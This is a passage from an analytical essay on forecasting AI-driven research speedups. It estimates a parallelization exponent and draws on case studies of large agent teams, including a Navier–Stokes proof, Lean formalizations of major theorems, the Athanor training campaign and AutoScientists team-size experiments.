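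The logs in step 6 matter because agents can duplicate work even when they share a record. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents shared their attempts and notes. Two of them made the same change two minutes apart and got the same score. The second agent repeated the work because it hadn't read the log since the first submitted its change. Better tools for sharing notes could raise λ with little effort if most of the loss comes from cases like this, but they won't help much if it comes from agents waiting for GPUs.

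With five repeats and both GPU budgets, the whole design would cost around $2 million, assuming $5 per agent-hour and $3.50 per GPU-hour. That is a lot for a university but very little for a leading AI company. The cost could be lower, since Athanor's agents used no tokens while they waited.

Even a precise λ from this experiment would apply most directly to research whose results can be scored quickly. Fortune reports that Karpathy wants swarms of agents to tune small models and then try the most promising ideas on larger ones. Testing the winning changes on a larger model would show how much of the measured progress carries over.

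### If λ falls from 0.7 to 0.5

Suppose the experiment succeeds and a forecaster lowers their estimate of agents' λ from 0.7 to 0.5. Suppose also that software currently doubles once a year, β is 0.6, and compute stays fixed, but better software lets more agents run on it. Automation multiplies research labour by 100, which is fairly modest, since Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* projects orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

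The effect depends on whether the forecaster also changes the λ of human researchers. If not, β stays at 0.6. If human λ falls to 0.5 as well, β has to fall to 0.43 to fit the same history of human progress.

| | Old forecast: λ = 0.7, β = 0.6 | Only agents' λ falls: λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 | Human λ falls too: λ = 0.5, β = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate increase in the pace of progress | 25 times | 10 times | 10 times |
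| First doubling of software | 14 days | 38 days | 36 days |
| Tenth doubling | 8 days | 70 days | 23 days |
| All ten doublings | 15 weeks | 75 weeks | 41 weeks |

Forecast progress is slower in both cases, but λ falls below β only in the middle column, so each doubling there takes longer than the last. Software still improves about a thousandfold. Tadepalli compares the growing number of agents to population growth in an economy, and in this column the population doesn't grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research.

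These dates come from the simplest form of the equation. If experiment compute has half the weight and doesn't grow, the immediate increase is fivefold at a λ of 0.7 and threefold at 0.5, so the disagreement about λ matters less. The gap also narrows if each round of improvement has a minimum length, a possibility Ord considers. If a round takes at least two weeks and can at most double the software, the old forecast's ten doublings take 20 weeks instead of 15, while the two slower forecasts don't change.

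## What large working teams of agents add

By late 2026, companies and universities had published several projects in which agents did real research together and a program could check the results. Forecasters can study such teams without waiting for a controlled experiment on team size.

| Project | Agents | Time | What people did | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 to formalize it | Chose the problems, moved agents between them and pooled their insights | Lean |
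| Formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens | 11 days | Wrote the goal and sometimes set priorities | Lean and two outside checkers |
| Formal classification of finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | Supplied a plan and directed the agents | Lean |
| Athanor, which trained a small language model | 4 | 104 hours | Set the goal and supplied tools, data and starter code | A fixed test and a hidden one |
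| AutoScientists, on GPT training | 9 | 71 experiments | Supplied the task and a starting program | Measured prediction error |

In every row, a program scored the result, and the agents ran on strong models for many hours or days. These projects therefore pass the first, third and fourth checks more easily than any simulated society does. They also mostly pass the second, since people told the agents what to achieve and let them work out how. It is much less clear what they show about how team size affects speed.

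### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, is whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a flow can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents ran on an unreleased model much stronger than the company's GPT-6 Astra.

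OpenAI started groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Agents could message the rest of their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For the Navier–Stokes problem, staff gave some groups the versions that would lead to a proof that fluids stay smooth, and other groups the versions that would lead to a disproof.

They also set the agents some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these in about 50 hours. It was the same question for a fluid without viscosity, which the Euler equations describe. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, moved agents from the others to it and showed them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this help.

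People therefore supplied much of the research judgement. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise says that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. The company had also heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, which suggested that solutions were within reach. The rumour turned out to be about work by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, which OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw. Using an outside force was also a known approach. Scientific American credits the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with realizing that this term, which most experts leave out, might be enough to break the equations.

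The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. For 10,000 agents, that would average 270 messages and 13 million tokens each. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost at "millions of dollars".

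It is tempting to look for a parallelization exponent here, because the announcement gives two team sizes and two times. But the Euler and Navier–Stokes problems differ in difficulty, and the larger team had the smaller team's solution and, for part of the time, a better model. To find λ, OpenAI would have had to set 100 agents to work on Navier–Stokes too. Even if we assume that all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, the result fits very different values:

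| λ | Time 100 agents would have needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88 hours |
| 0.4 | 23 days |
| 0.7 | 92 days |

In the first row, 100 agents would have found the proof just as fast, and the other 9,900 added nothing. This seems unlikely, but the team's success doesn't rule it out. A comparison run with 1,000 agents over the same period would cost roughly $650,000 at public prices, though it would need a new problem because the proof is now public.

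The 88 hours also leave out work that led nowhere and work on other problems. About 170 billion of the 300 billion tokens went to other problems, and the announcement reports only two solutions, one of them to an easier problem. To estimate how often a team this large succeeds, a forecaster would need a list of everything it attempted and how close it came to solving each problem.

### Why formal proofs suit large teams

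The other two mathematical projects rewrote known proofs for the proof checker Lean. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. In August 2026, Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents formalize a simplified version of that proof, which took 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. The Lean version has 13 million lines. Humans wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line goal, though they occasionally told the agents which part to finish first.

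The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. This history fits well with Trammell's idea of a ceiling that better coordination tools can raise. But it is a single before-and-after comparison, and the platform's main designer also works at Anthropic.

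The tree works because an agent can use a theorem before anyone has proved it. Once the team has written down theorems A, B and C, one agent can show that C follows from A and B while two others prove A and B. The agent working on C needs only the statements of A and B. Experiments rarely allow this kind of parallel work. For example, a researcher who wants to improve the second stage of a training process needs the actual model from the first stage, not just a description of what that model should be like.

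The agents' work is also easy to combine. Lean deterministically accepts or rejects each proof, so no further review is needed, and an accepted theorem stays proved whatever the other agents do. An agent can therefore contribute to one part of the project while knowing very little about the rest.

Lean doesn't check whether a statement is useful, and it can't stop agents from spending days trying to prove a false one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones early. The agents were worse at judging how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major step, and they finished it that evening. The theorem count is a much better record of progress than the agents' forecasts, but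 some theorems represent more progress than others. The count rose by about 1,000 a day over the first two days and nearly 4,000 a day over the last five, which may only mean that the later theorems were easier.

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents, which had more help than those on the Fermat project. The project page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the plan that the agents started from and lists 31 human contributors. A forecast that credited the agents with all the work would leave those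 people out. The work also went beyond transcription, because the team found a flaw in one published argument and had to take another route.

Even formal proofs contain chains of steps in which each step depends on the one before. A Chinese project called FormaTheoria has been formalizing parts of the same classification. According to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), the project's map for one of these theorems contains 30,298 statements, and its longest chain has 458 steps. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for the ones it depends on, the project could keep an average of only 66 agents busy (30,298 ÷ 458). Writing the statements in advance removes much of that waiting.

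FormaTheoria works on independent tasks in parallel but makes changes one at a time when they could affect the whole project. This made it 4.2 times as fast as working without parallel tasks. The implied λ depends on how many tasks ran at once, since a 4.2-fold gain gives a λ of 0.69 with 8 workers but 0.35 with 64.

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalization can now do. The formal proofs probably show parallel work near its best. Forecasters should be similarly careful about applying the result to AI research, where nobody can write down the intermediate results before finding them.

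### Four agents and 32 processors

The Athanor campaign is closer to what takeoff models describe. Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight GPUs, tried to improve a raw language model with 4 billion parameters at six kinds of task, including mathematics and coding. They raised its average score from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the version its maker had tuned to follow instructions. On a separate set of questions that the agents didn't know existed, the score rose from 9.2 to 48.2, compared with 47.9 for the maker's version. The agents had therefore done more than fit the model to the test they could see.

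The agents were waiting 87% of the time because their jobs took much longer than their turns. Half of their turns lasted less than about four seconds, while a full evaluation typically took 26 minutes and a reinforcement-learning job 1.6 hours. Jobs occupied the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, and GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent less than 1% of the time, so faster agents would hardly have increased the number of experiments. Davidson and Houlden's formula predicts a 5.5-fold gain for agents that think 30 times as fast, but nearly all of that gain would have had to come from better choices of experiments.

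The division of costs supports the same conclusion. With Davidson and Houlden's values, a company that divided its budget perfectly would spend about 38% on running agents. Athanor's agents accounted for 9% of its costs. If 9% were the best share, the weight on labour would be 0.14 instead of 0.5, and a thousand times as many agents would make research 1.8 times as fast instead of 8 times.

That calculation is only a reason to be cautious about the standard weight, because nobody tried a different mix of agents and GPUs. More thought might well have helped. Within the first hour, all four agents chose the same collection of reasoning examples as their main source of training data, and none ran a controlled comparison with another source. They looked at 43 of the 447 available datasets. *Athanor* reports that the team's best score reached about 60 after it had spent $2,400, while the last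 six points cost about $8,000. An agent with better judgement could have spent some of that money on a less familiar idea.

The campaign also shows how much teamwork can depend on one instruction. For almost 16 hours, the agents read each other's files but left each other no notes and took none of each other's trained models. The operator then told them that the final result would count the team's best submission, and 56 seconds later one agent fetched a model from another. From hour 21, every new best model combined the work of several agents. A model trained by one agent alone had reached 61.7 on the measure the agents used during the campaign, and the final submission scored 66.1. But there was no comparison run without sharing, so some of the difference may come from the extra time.

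### When two agents do as well as nine

AutoScientists is the only project in the table that also tried smaller teams. Its default team has three analysts that propose changes to a program and six agents that test them. On GPT training, this team needed 34 experiments to reach a prediction error that a single agent reached after 65. The lead after 50 experiments was small, with an error of 0.9777 for the team and 0.9790 for the single agent. Gao, Fang and Zitnik, who built the system, ran the team three times and got final errors of 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780. One of the three teams therefore finished behind the single agent, despite running more experiments.

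They also tested four team sizes on three tasks. The other two tasks were to predict which drug candidates block a channel in the heart and how mutations change the way the coronavirus binds to human cells.

| Agents | GPT training (lower is better) | Heart-channel prediction (higher is better) | Virus binding (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9777 | 0.780 | 0.874 |
| 4 | 0.9778 | 0.803 | 0.835 |
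| 9 | 0.9777 | 0.867 | 0.670 |
| 14 | 0.9821 | 0.843 | 0.506 |

On GPT training, two agents did as well as nine, though not all team sizes ran the same number of experiments. This weakens the idea that a larger team chooses better experiments on this task. On the heart task, three runs with nine agents scored between 0.830 and 0.867, so the nine-agent team's lead over 14 agents may be luck. The decline on the virus task is less likely to be luck, because three runs with nine agents scored between 0.635 and 0.685, well below the single run with two agents, and the team of 14 did worse still.

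A larger team may still finish sooner if it can run more experiments at once. *AutoScientists* projects that nine agents would need about 8 rounds to do what two do in 26, which would mean a λ of about 0.8. But the agents actually took turns, so the projection assumes perfect parallel work. It also lets the larger team run more experiments in each round.

Another test varied the number of GPUs and kept the team the same. Each experiment trains a model for five minutes, and the team averaged one completed experiment every 9.7 minutes with one GPU, 6.4 with two and 4.4 with four. A simple fit to these times suggests that even unlimited GPUs wouldn't bring the average below about two and a half minutes, because the agents still have to reason and handle files. That work took up a large part of the time here but almost none in Athanor, where a job could run for hours. The right weight on labour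 in a takeoff model therefore probably depends on how long the experiments take, and a company that moved its research to shorter experiments would gain more from its agents.

### Selected successes and human supervision

Companies are more likely to announce a team that solved a famous problem than one that spent the same money and failed. Reporting the share of all their research that agents lead would avoid this bias, but it wouldn't measure speed.

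If agents did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the work would be finished only about 1.3 times as fast. The company could gain more by shifting its research towards work that agents can lead, or less if supervising the agents takes a lot of its researchers' time.

People supervising AI tools can quickly fall behind. In a pilot reported in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI. The AI Worked* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026), three teams of four researchers had 100 minutes to produce a paper with AI tools. All three complained that they couldn't absorb or check the tools' output, and one decided to design its experiment without AI. The deadline was artificially tight and nobody scored the papers, so the pilot can't show how much time supervision takes in a normal laboratory.

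Supervisors can also keep a search broad. OpenAI's staff encouraged the Navier–Stokes groups to try different approaches, whereas Athanor's agents, who got no research advice, settled on one main source of data within an hour. Anyone making a forecast for a fully automated laboratory has to assume that agents can keep the search broad themselves.
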